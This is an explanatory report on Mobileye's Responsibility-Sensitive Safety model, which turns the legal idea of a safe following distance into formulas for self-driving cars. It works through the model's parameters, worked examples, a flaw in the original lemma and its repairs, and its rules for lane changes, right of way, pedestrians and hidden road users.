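# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: turning "keep a safe distance" into equations

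## What is vague about "keep a safe distance"?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it on behalf of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Human drivers work from phrases such as "keep a safe distance" and "take reasonable care", which traffic law has relied on for decades. An engineer who wants to check a car's behaviour against one of these phrases has to turn it into a quantity first. RSS replaces the phrases with formulas whose numerical inputs include a response time and the hardest braking that one driver should expect of another.

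### How traffic law words the duty

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a treaty that sets common traffic rules for its member states. States signed it on 8 November 1968 and it took effect on 21 May 1977, according to *Convention on Road Traffic* in the treaty database LegaCarta. Article 13 requires a driver following another vehicle to keep "a sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front "should suddenly slow down or stop". It doesn't specify how long that distance is or how hard the vehicle in front might brake. The article also requires "due and proper care" and a speed at which the driver can stop within "his range of forward vision". Drivers can also break the treaty by being too cautious, since Article 13 forbids them to hold up others by travelling abnormally slowly without proper cause, and Article 17 forbids abrupt braking unless safety requires it.

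Some national traffic codes specify a number for the safe distance. France once required only a "sufficient" safety distance, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A decree of November 2001 changed the rule. Article R412-12 of the traffic code now defines a sufficient distance as the distance the vehicle covers in at least two seconds, according to *Article R412-12 du Code de la route*, a page from OPPBTP, the French construction industry's safety body. Heavy vehicles following one another outside towns must stay at least 50 metres apart. The European Union's directive on road tunnels also uses two seconds for cars and doubles the distance for heavy vehicles, according to a survey by CEDR, the association of European road directors.

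Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, gives conflicting advice on following distance. It recommends a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least twice that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on ice, but also advises drivers "never to get closer than the overall stopping distance". At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds, while its stopping distance is 96 metres, or 3.1 seconds of travel at that speed, according to figures in *Campaign urges drivers to use the two-second rule* from UKROEd, which runs Britain's courses for traffic offenders. A driver 75 metres behind the next car therefore meets the two-second recommendation but is closer than the stopping distance. The conflict comes from an unstated assumption about how quickly the car in front can stop. A gap as long as the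 full stopping distance protects the follower even if that car stops instantly, but two seconds can be enough only if the car in front also needs some road to stop.

Another approach in American law limits speed by what the driver can see. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4511.21* bars driving too fast to stop "within the assured clear distance ahead". The driver has to judge how much of the road is assuredly clear, and the statute gives no figure.

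### Where "safe" runs out

Two cars are travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) on a dry, straight road in daylight. The table lists progressively smaller gaps between them. The stopping distance in its last column is about 65 metres, interpolated for 90 km/h (56 mph) from the 53 metres at 50 mph and 73 metres at 60 mph in Irwin Mitchell's *Road Traffic Offence Information*, a law firm's reproduction of the standard British figures.

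| Gap | Time gap | At least two seconds? | At least the stopping distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4.0 s | yes | yes |
| 75 m | 3.0 s | yes | yes |
| 60 m | 2.4 s | yes | no |
| 50 m | 2.0 s | yes, just | no |
| 40 m | 1.6 s | no | no |
| 25 m | 1.0 s | no | no |
| 5 m | 0.2 s | no | no |

Almost everyone would agree that 100 metres is a safe distance here and that 5 metres is not. At 40 or 50 metres, people who understand the word "safe" can hesitate or disagree. Drivers' behaviour doesn't settle the question either. According to older French figures, in another reply published by the Assemblée nationale, about one driver in four followed the vehicle ahead by less than two seconds, and more than half did so in dense traffic.

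Gaps in this middle stretch are borderline cases, neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. A vague predicate has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases, with no sharp line between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates two kinds of borderline case. A better method of inquiry can settle a relative one, as when a parent who cannot tell by looking whether a child is obese calculates the child's body mass index. No method can settle an absolute one, because the problem is in the concept. "Safe distance" has both kinds. Whether the rear car would hit the front one from 40 metres depends on tyres, brakes and reaction times, all of which engineers can measure. If they find that the gap carries some small probability of a crash, somebody must still decide whether that probability is small enough to count as safe, which further measurement of the car cannot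 settle.

The middle stretch also gives rise to the old sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. A gap of 100 metres is safe. It seems absurd that one centimetre could turn a safe gap into an unsafe one, so if any gap is safe, the gap one centimetre shorter is safe too. After 9,500 such steps, a gap of 5 metres also counts as safe. That conclusion is false, so the step must fail somewhere, and in classical logic that means there is a single centimetre at which safety ends. The way people use the word "safe" doesn't seem to pick out that centimetre. It is also unclear where the doubtful stretch begins. The encyclopedia makes the same point about twilight, which lies between day and night but has no sharp beginning.

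Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, described vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". His example is an invented word for numbers, "nice". Any number above 15 is nice and any number below 13 is not, but the definition does not cover 14. Knowing more arithmetic would not settle whether 14 is nice, because the word has too little meaning, but a speaker can decide to give it more. This report uses Fine's term precisification for one way of drawing a sharp line that respects the clear cases. Fine insisted that such a decision is "an extension, not change" in the meaning, so whatever was definitely true before must remain true afterwards.

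Precisifications must also respect the logical links between borderline cases, which Fine called penumbral connections. His example is a blob of colour on the border of pink and red, which different precisifications may make pink or red but none may make both. Similarly, if a precisification counts a following distance of 40 metres as safe at a given speed and in given conditions, it must count 41 metres as safe too. On the theory Fine favoured, a vague sentence is true when it is true under every admissible way of making the language completely precise. "100 metres is a safe gap at 90 km/h on this road" would therefore be true. "45 metres is a safe gap" would be true on some precisifications and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

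In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a more radical operation called explication, in which a theorist replaces an everyday concept with an exact one because the exact one is more useful. The replacement has to resemble the old concept, but it may reclassify some of its clear cases. Carnap's example was the zoologists' exact concept of a fish, which excludes whales although people had long called them fish. Zoologists accepted this change because they could make more general statements about a class without whales. So a formula for safe distance that labels some plainly dangerous gap "safe" fails as a precisification, though someone might still defend it as an explication by pointing to what it makes possible.

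### Rules, standards and reasonable care

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as "keep two seconds", settles in advance what counts as compliance. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", describes the required conduct in general terms and leaves a judge or jury to decide afterwards whether the driver met it. Legislators often use both. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4511.34 Space between moving vehicles* forbids a driver to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", with due regard for speed, traffic and the condition of the highway. It also forbids truck drivers outside towns to come within 300 feet of another truck while climbing towards a crest that hides the road beyond.

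A rule is easier to know beforehand, but it gives the wrong answer in cases its drafters did not have in mind. Soon after the French decree, the deputy Hervé Morin made this complaint to the government in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 73515*. At 130 km/h the new minimum was 73 metres, so a driver at that distance would escape a fine, yet several driving experts held that avoiding a crash took 170 metres. A precise number also does not guarantee precise enforcement. When another deputy asked how the gap would be measured, the government replied, in a text from the Assemblée nationale, that police stop drivers in "flagrant" cases.

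Ohio's assured clear distance rule falls between the two types. It contains no number, but in *State v. Klein* (1998) the Ohio Court of Appeals treated it as "a specific requirement". Snow or ice on the road does not excuse a violation, so drivers must go slowly enough to be able to stop in those conditions.

The broadest of these standards is the duty of care in tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from those who harmed them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it as a duty to exercise "reasonable care" in acts that could harm others. They write that what counts as careful follows social norms that change over time, and that courts clarify it case by case as they rule on past accidents. They also point out that a careful driver cannot prepare for the worst that everybody else might do, since nobody could then drive. Instead, drivers make reasonable assumptions about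 how badly others may behave and plan for that much. The researchers call a set of such assumptions an "interpretation" of the duty of care.

### What Mobileye proposed

The stated aim of RSS is to formalise one such interpretation for self-driving cars. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the three researchers, presented the model in October 2017, shortly after the chipmaker Intel had bought the company, as Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* reported. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) describes the target as the implicit rules of the road. Explicit rules, such as speed limits, are easy to program. Following distance belongs with the implicit ones, which people learn as common sense; Mobileye calls the two-second rule an intuitive way to keep a safe gap without calculating speeds, reaction time and braking capability. RSS does that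 calculation, with a formula for the minimum gap, and it covers other situations by formalising five maxims:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others grant, and do not seize it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

These maxims are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others, but they cannot guarantee that it will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a highway with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, its own planning cannot prevent the collision, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep the car in the parking lot. The name includes the word "responsibility" because the model has to define who is to blame for a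 crash as well as how far apart cars should be.

Two of the paper's three goals for its interpretation of the law are that it be sound and useful. A sound interpretation agrees with how people interpret the duty of care, and the researchers also want to prove that there would be no accidents if every road user followed it. A useful interpretation lets the car drive with some agility, without confusing other drivers or blocking traffic. The paper gives the example of a rule that a car may change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. This is a possible reading of "careful", but in most societies it would leave the car waiting and the traffic stuck behind it. Soundness and usefulness can conflict, because the more bad behaviour a car prepares for, the more timidly it drives.

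The remaining goal is that the interpretation be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can prove that a car follows it. Some readings of "careful" rule this out, because a harmless-looking action now might lead to an accident much later through a chain of events that nobody could check in advance. Mobileye cares about this goal because the company argues against the obvious alternative, which is to drive many miles and count the crashes. The paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and supposes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours, a target it borrows from airbags and aviation. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

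A short calculation supports this. If a system crashes with probability p in any hour, its chance of driving 1/p hours without a crash is (1 − p)^(1/p). The paper shows that this is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%, and for very small p it is close to 37%. A test of that length would therefore often fail to tell a flawed system from a perfect one. The researchers add that testing must start over after any change to the planning software. They also say that simulated miles don't solve the problem, since a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not capture how human drivers react to the next.

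The 30 billion mile figure depends heavily on the safety target. By the same reasoning, matching human drivers would take 30 million miles, which is a large test but a conceivable one. Restarting the count after each change is also a strict assumption, because it ignores what engineers learned from an almost identical earlier version. The argument about explanation is stronger. A crash count can show that a car is dangerous without showing which decision was wrong, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to be able to give the reason when a car kills someone. They offer a proof instead, but it covers only the car's decisions. Errors in perception need separate testing, which they estimate would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

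## How does the model compute a safe following distance?

The RSS formula computes how much distance a car needs to stop without hitting the car in front if that car suddenly brakes hard. Many emergency braking systems use a simpler measure called time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a follow-up paper on driver assistance, gives an example where this measure goes wrong. A car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s. If the system brakes when the time to collision falls to two seconds, it brakes at a gap of 2 centimetres and treats 3 centimetres as safe. With a response time of half a second and moderate braking values, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 14 metres.

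### The definition and its four parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a definition for two cars travelling in the same direction on a straight, single-lane road. The gap is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision under the following conditions. The front car brakes, at any rate up to a stated maximum. The rear car may accelerate for a short time, up to another stated maximum, and must then brake at or above a stated minimum until it stops. The definition therefore has four parameters:

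- ρ, the response time, is the time the rear car has before it must start braking.
- a_max,accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- a_min,brake is the least braking the rear car must apply afterwards.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking that the definition allows for in the front car.

Three of the parameters (ρ, a_max,accel and a_min,brake) are commitments about the rear car, which its designers can build it to meet. The fourth, a_max,brake, is an assumption about the front car. The "min" and "max" in these names therefore don't refer to the weakest and strongest brakes on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rear car cannot determine exactly how hard the front car can brake, and that the front car may be physically able to brake harder than the assumed value.

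The definition assumes that the rear car behaves as badly as the parameters allow, even speeding up while the front car brakes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* argues that assuming the worst case removes the need to estimate what other road users intend.

Writers on RSS interpret a_min,brake differently. Mobileye describes it as the smallest reasonable braking that a human driver is likely to use in the situation. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls it the rear car's maximum comfortable braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, call it the rear car's minimum braking capability. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² might brake comfortably at only 3 or 4, so the interpretation can change the safe distance a great deal.

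### From the definition to the formula

We can turn the definition into a distance using only school mechanics. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres.

The rear car starts at speed v_r and accelerates at the maximum rate, a_max,accel, for the response time ρ. It covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_max,accel. It then brakes at a_min,brake and travels a further (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) metres before it stops. The front car brakes at a_max,brake from speed v_f and travels v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) before it stops.

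The front car starts ahead by the length of the gap. The rear car therefore stops short of it if the gap plus the front car's braking distance exceeds everything the rear car covers. Rearranging gives the minimum safe distance, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state as a lemma:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

The model measures the safe distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, and sets it to zero if the calculation gives a negative number. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is behind one at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs about 20 metres to stop and the front car needs about 56, so any gap counts as safe.

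Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the formula with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the distance is large enough and no larger than necessary, since with any smaller gap, some behaviour within the stated limits ends in a crash.

The idea of comparing two stopping points is much older than RSS. In *A behavioural car-following model for computer simulation*, Gipps (1981) assumed that each driver picks a speed from which he could stop safely if the vehicle ahead came to a sudden stop. His model includes a reaction time, a braking rate for the follower and an estimate of how hard the leader will brake, which the follower can't observe directly. Gipps solved for the follower's speed given the gap, while RSS solves for the gap given both speeds. He added an extra margin to the reaction time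 and proved that a driver who starts in a safe state can stay in one indefinitely, provided the driver hasn't underestimated how hard the leader will brake. The main difference is that Gipps wanted to reproduce how traffic flows, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a rule that a car must obey, and they use induction to extend the formula into a guarantee for a whole journey.

### A worked example

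The table again uses two cars travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s). In the baseline, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Each of the next four rows changes one value. Distances are in metres and rounded separately, so some rows add up only approximately.

| Case | Rear car, response time | Rear car, braking | Front car, braking | Minimum gap | Time gap |
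|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.8 | 84.5 | 39.1 | 58.2 | 2.3 s |
| Response time 1 s | 26.0 | 91.1 | 39.1 | 78.1 | 3.1 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 12.8 | 56.3 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 1.2 s |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 12.8 | 84.5 | 31.3 | 66.0 | 2.6 s |
| Front car stops instantly | 12.8 | 84.5 | 0 | 97.3 | 3.9 s |
| Two-second rule | – | – | – | 50.0 | 2.0 s |

Among the ordinary changes, raising the rear car's braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² has the largest effect, almost halving the gap. Doubling the response time adds about 20 metres. The car covers 13 of these before braking, and the other 7 are extra braking distance, because it accelerates for longer and starts braking at a higher speed. The permitted acceleration also matters mainly because of this higher speed. In the baseline, it adds only 0.25 metres during the response time, but it raises the speed at which braking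 starts from 25 to 26 m/s, which adds more than 6 metres of braking distance.

The baseline gap is close to the two-second rule at this speed. Hasuo's example values differ from the baseline only in the response time, 0.3 s, and give 50.4 metres, almost exactly two seconds. The two rules diverge as speed changes, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while a two-second gap grows in proportion to it. With the baseline values and two cars at the same speed, the formula gives about 23 metres at 50 km/h, where two seconds is 28 metres, and about 109 metres at 130 km/h, where two seconds is 72. The two rules give the same distance at roughly 70 km/h.

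The formula also accounts for differences in speed, which the two-second rule ignores. If the rear car is doing 25 m/s, the baseline gap rises from 58 to 72 metres when the front car is doing 20 m/s, and falls to 41 metres when the front car is doing 30 m/s.

### Soundness against usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the parameters control the trade-off between soundness and usefulness, using a_max,brake as an example. A higher value makes the model more sound, because fewer real drivers will brake harder than it allows for, but it also makes the car more defensive. The researchers say normal traffic could not flow if the value were infinite, because the rear car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still.

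In the table, this extra caution lengthens the gap by 7.8 metres when a_max,brake rises from 8 to 10 m/s², and by 39 metres when it rises from 8 m/s² to infinity. The infinite case assumes that the front car stops instantly, which is also the assumption behind the Highway Code's advice to stay back by the full stopping distance. It gives a longer gap than the British figure of about 65 metres for this speed because the example's rear car brakes more gently. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 1,420 cars an hour with the baseline values and about 880 in the infinite case.

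The computed gap can be too short if a real car exceeds an assumed limit. The baseline gap of 58.2 metres, for example, assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car does the worst that the rules permit, the rear car needs another 7.8 metres to stop and hits the stationary front car at about 28 km/h.

Errors about the rear car's own brakes can be worse. Suppose a designer assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and so sets a gap of 30 metres, but it manages only 4 m/s². In the same worst case, it hits the front car at about 54 km/h. A high a_min,brake therefore makes the car more useful only if the car can brake that hard. The 30-metre gap satisfies RSS with the assumed values, but at 1.2 seconds it would break the French two-second minimum.

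The trade-off is less simple in a line of cars. Gipps simulated seven identical cars in a row, each with a braking limit of 3 m/s², and briefly disturbed the speed of the first. When each driver assumed that the car ahead might brake at 3.5 m/s², the disturbance faded as it passed down the line. When each driver assumed only 2.5 m/s², it grew. Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder therefore requires a longer gap but can also smooth traffic, which counts towards usefulness. Gipps's cars follow his own speed rule, so the result doesn't carry over directly to cars that use RSS.

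Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulation should fix the values, which may differ between road conditions, such as dry road and ice, and between human and robotic drivers. A robotic car usually responds faster and can brake more effectively than a typical human driver, so they suggest that its a_min,brake can be larger.

### A condition that the lemma leaves out

That suggestion can cause trouble because the proof of the formula checks for a collision at only two moments, the start and the point when both cars have stopped. This is enough if the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. In that case, once the cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either the one at the start or the one at the end.

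If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the gap can be smallest while both cars are still moving and then widen again. The formula doesn't account for this minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in the proof that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake, but they omit this condition from the definition and the statement of the lemma. They don't propose a robotic car that violates it, but an engineer who took only the formula from the paper could easily choose values that do, for example for a car with excellent brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry.

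Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s. To keep the example simple, the rear car doesn't accelerate during that time. It then brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car brakes at 5 m/s² from the start. The rear car needs 43.75 m to stop and the front car needs 62.5 m, so the formula gives a negative number and the safe distance is set to zero. The table shows what happens before the cars stop.

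| Time after the front vehicle brakes | Front speed | Rear speed | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 22.5 m/s | 25 m/s | −0.63 m |
| 1.0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | −1.25 m |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m/s | 15 m/s | −0.63 m |
| 5.0 s | 0 | 0 | +18.75 m |

The rear car must therefore start more than 1.25 metres back. The formula classes a gap of 1 metre as safe, but at that distance the rear car hits the front vehicle after about 0.7 seconds, while both are travelling at more than 75 km/h. The formula is thus not a precisification in Fine's sense.

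Koopman and colleagues found this problem in a joint project between Edge Case Research and Intel to validate RSS. Their repair adds two distances. The first is how much the gap closes during the response time, (v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a_max,accel + a_max,brake)ρ². The second is how much it closes from then until the speeds match, u² / (2(a_min,brake − a_max,brake)), where u is the difference in speed at the end of the response time. In the example each distance is 0.625 metres, which gives the missing 1.25 metres. When the rear car is faster at the end of the response time and has better brakes, they use the larger of this sum and the distance from the original formula.

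As printed, the repaired formula can give too long a distance. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 7.9, with the other values unchanged. The original formula gives 12 metres, which is correct because the front car stops first and the gap is smallest when both have stopped. The repaired formula gives about 79 metres because it extends the calculation to the moment when the speeds would match, long after both cars have stopped. This error is on the safe side, but it would make the car keep far more distance than it needs.

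A third condition, available before Mobileye published RSS, fixes this. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used the proof assistant Isabelle to turn the Vienna Convention's "sufficient distance" into checkable formulas. They used a separate formula for a collision while both cars are braking, which applies only if the rear car is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the front car. They set the reaction time to zero, reasoning that an autonomous vehicle reacts almost instantly, so their result can't simply replace the RSS formula. Applying their three conditions at the end of the response time would give the right answer in both examples.

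Later work on RSS and related rules deals with the condition in different ways. *Vision Zero* doesn't add it, but extends the definition to any pattern of braking, including gradual braking that avoids jolting the passengers. This definition is sound because it requires both cars to stop without colliding at any point, but the formula derived from it again compares only stopping distances.

Strauss and Mitsch list the inequality among the preconditions of their proof, and Hasuo calls it "crucial". *SanDRA* (2025), which formalises the German safe-distance rule for a driving system that uses a language model, also requires the leading vehicle to be able to brake harder than the one behind. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, instead uses the hardest braking that each car can physically achieve, and also requires that the gap never become negative while both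 cars are braking.

A designer can also avoid the problem without changing the formula by setting a_min,brake no higher than a_max,brake, even if the car can brake harder. In the example at 25 m/s, lowering a_min,brake from 10 to 5 m/s² raises the required gap from zero to 12.5 metres. That is ten times the 1.25 metres physically needed, but only half a second of travel.

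## How does it treat lane changes, right of way, hidden road users and blame?

The formula in the previous section covers one lane and one direction of travel. For all other situations, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues again define a safe distance by assuming the worst behaviour within stated limits, then state what each road user must do once the distance becomes unsafe. They call this duty the proper response and also use it to assign blame for a crash.

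### Sideways distance

A car can keep its forward speed at exactly zero by standing still, but a moving car always wanders a little in its lane, so it can't keep its sideways speed at exactly zero. If every wobble counted as a move towards the next lane, ordinary driving would break the rules. The paper therefore allows a small tolerance, a distance called μ (the Greek letter mu), and considers a strip of that width centred on the car's present position in the lane. If the car drifts and returns to its starting point before leaving the strip, its sideways speed counts as zero. If it leaves without returning, its sideways speed is its average speed on the way out. Because the test depends on where the car goes next, an investigator can apply it directly to a recording, but a self-driving car has to estimate the result for nearby cars.

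RSS calculates the safe sideways distance by assuming that both cars accelerate towards each other at a stated maximum rate a during the response time ρ, then brake sideways at a stated minimum rate b. The distance is safe if a gap of at least μ remains when both have stopped moving sideways. A car that starts with sideways speed v towards the other covers ½(v + v_ρ)ρ + v_ρ²/(2b) metres, where v_ρ = v + ρa is its speed at the end of the response time. The minimum distance is μ plus this amount for each car.

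Suppose μ is 10 centimetres, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 0.2 m/s² and b is 0.8 m/s². Two cars driving straight then need 16 centimetres between them, or 1.41 metres if one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s. The paper applies the definition to every point of each vehicle, so it also covers a long trailer or a car with an open door.

### Which distance became unsafe last

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, and cars in a queue are always too close sideways, but neither is dangerous on its own. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last.

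If the cars were side by side, the safe sideways distance was the last to be lost, so the cars must respond sideways. During the response time, each car may still accelerate sideways up to the limit. It must then brake sideways until its sideways speed is zero, and after that any sideways movement must be away from the other car. A car driving straight already meets this requirement, so in practice only the drifting car has to act.

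If one car was behind the other, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, and the rear car must brake as described in the previous section. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake until the distance is safe again. If both distances become unsafe at the same moment, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the lengthwise response.

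These rules define what it means to cut in recklessly. If a driver moves into a lane too close in front of another car, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, so the driver cutting in must stop moving sideways. The lengthwise formula sets the minimum gap. With the baseline values and both cars at 25 m/s, a cut-in that leaves 60 metres is acceptable. If a_max,brake rises from 8 to 10 m/s², the minimum gap becomes 66 metres and the same cut-in is reckless.

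The order of events matters in overtaking too. In its analysis of common crash types, Mobileye considers a car that drifts into the opposite lane close in front of an oncoming car. Only the drifting car has sideways motion to stop, so it alone is responsible if they crash. If it entered the opposite lane while the oncoming car was still far away, the lengthwise distance is the last to become unsafe, and both cars must brake to a stop. The car in its own lane may brake more gently, at a separate rate, a_min,brake,correct. If neither brakes, both are responsible.

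Other drivers do not always respond properly, and the last of the five maxims requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing. The paper turns this into a duty to make an evasive manoeuvre, which applies when three things are true:

- The situation is dangerous and the other car has not made its proper response.
- Some manoeuvre would avoid the collision and end the danger within a planning time T, if the other car carries on as it is.
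- That manoeuvre respects the car's proper response to everybody else, and uses no more than the permitted steering and braking.

For evasive manoeuvres, RSS uses what the paper calls a naive prediction, in which the other car keeps its present acceleration or brakes until it stops. Elsewhere, RSS assumes the worst that another car may do. An evasive manoeuvre can therefore fail if the other driver does something new. The manoeuvre must also respect the car's duties to everybody else, which is what "without causing another one" means in the model. For example, a car may not swerve out of one crash by cutting in on a third car.

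### Right of way

Cars at a T-junction do not all share one lengthwise direction, as they do on a straight road. Seen from the main road, a car approaching on the side road moves sideways at high speed, so the sideways rule would make main-road drivers slow down for every car coming up to a stop sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure each car's movement along its own route and let one route have priority over another. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if any of the conditions in the table holds. The condition that held just before the situation became dangerous determines who must act.

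| Why the distance was safe | Who must brake when it stops being safe |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could stop before entering the other route | The car without priority |
| One car was nearer the crossing, and the other could stop behind it even if it braked hard | The car behind, even if it has priority |
| The cars could not reach the crossing at the same time | Both cars |

The middle row is the formal version of "right of way is given, not taken". The paper's example is a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, while another approaches on green. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not always blame the car on red for a crash, because nobody expects a driver to plough into a stationary car just because the light is green. Green gives a route priority, but the approaching car must still stop if it has room. With the baseline values from the previous section, a car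 doing 50 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop.

Mobileye admits that if the approaching car had room to brake and did not, it may be solely responsible under RSS, although people would often put some of the blame on the driver who violated the right of way. The company replies that a self-driving car is never cleared under RSS when human judgement would blame it. A self-driving car with priority will always give way when it can, and one without priority can merge assertively but safely. This reply works only when the self-driving car has priority. If it pulls out and a human driver with priority has room to brake but does not, the self-driving car is cleared under RSS, even though Mobileye says people would often blame a driver who did the same. Ordinary traffic rules would still forbid the self-driving car to run a red light.

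The right-of-way maxim is also harder to formalise than it looks. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, translated several RSS maxims into a formal logic of what an agent ought to do. If nobody may take the right of way and nobody has to give it, traffic stops, so they added a duty for the cars as a group to give it to somebody. Their first translation also had an absurd result for a car that slides into a junction on a wet road. Because the car cannot avoid proceeding, it has a duty to make everybody else give way, which it has no power to do.

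These problems affect the one-line maxim more than the 2017 definitions, which use priorities and stopping distances and don't involve anyone "giving" right of way. But the definitions share one gap with the maxim, in that they only limit what cars may do and never require anyone to go. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set aside the maxims on limited visibility and avoidable crashes as "too vague for formalization". The 2017 paper does have definitions for both, though they depend on quantities, such as T, that it doesn't specify.

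The wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe has no lanes, but its routes are still clear, so the rules above apply. Car parks have neither lanes nor clear routes, so the paper compares the sets of paths that each car could follow if it braked or carried on. It assumes that a car's turning circle changes only at a limited rate.

### Pedestrians

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians as road users with their own routes, priorities and parameters. Pedestrians have priority over cars in a residential street, but cars have priority on a faster road with a pavement, where drivers need not worry that somebody on the pavement will suddenly run out.

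In one example, a pedestrian is standing on a residential road and might set off in any direction. With a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian covers 25 centimetres while speeding up to 1 m/s and another 25 while stopping. A car must therefore be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where the pedestrian was standing.

When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, the driver may assume that the pedestrian will stay put, so the driver can keep to a normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must stop. If there is no longer room, the car is not responsible for the collision.

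The last pedestrian is running along a residential road at 10 km/h. The paper says that with the same parameters the runner needs roughly 15 metres to stop, so a car should not enter the runner's path closer than that. If the car enters further away and the runner hits it anyway, the runner is responsible. However, the formula gives only about 5 metres with the stated parameters: 1.4 during the response time at the initial speed, 0.25 from accelerating, and 3.6 for stopping. To need 15 metres, the runner would have to slow down at only about 0.5 m/s². Mobileye repeats the 15-metre figure in its own document and uses it in an argument about hidden children.

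### Road users nobody can see

If drivers had to assume that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, a driver whose view of a main road was blocked by a building could never pull out, because an unseen car could always be going fast enough to hit them. The paper therefore names "unreasonable situations" that a driver may assume will not happen. These assumptions apply only before the exposure time, which is the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight to the other road user. From then on, the ordinary rules apply.

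RSS assumes that a hidden vehicle's forward and sideways speeds lie within upper and lower limits set for each place on the map. These limits depend on priority and the layout of the road. For example, when a car creeps out of a side road, a car on the main road needs room to stop for it. With the baseline values, the driver creeping out must be able to see about 35 metres along the main road if hidden cars travel at up to 50 km/h, and about 62 metres if they travel at up to 70 km/h. Drivers must also not create an unreasonable situation by driving too fast where others cannot see them.

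The other assumption is that hidden road users have not already broken the rules. Without it, a driver following another car on a motorway would have to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden just in front of that car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that at 30 m/s this would require a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel, even with very hard braking of 10 m/s² and no response time. They reject this as too defensive because highway drivers commonly keep much less. Their standard for excessive caution here is therefore how people drive, even though French law requires a longer gap of two seconds.

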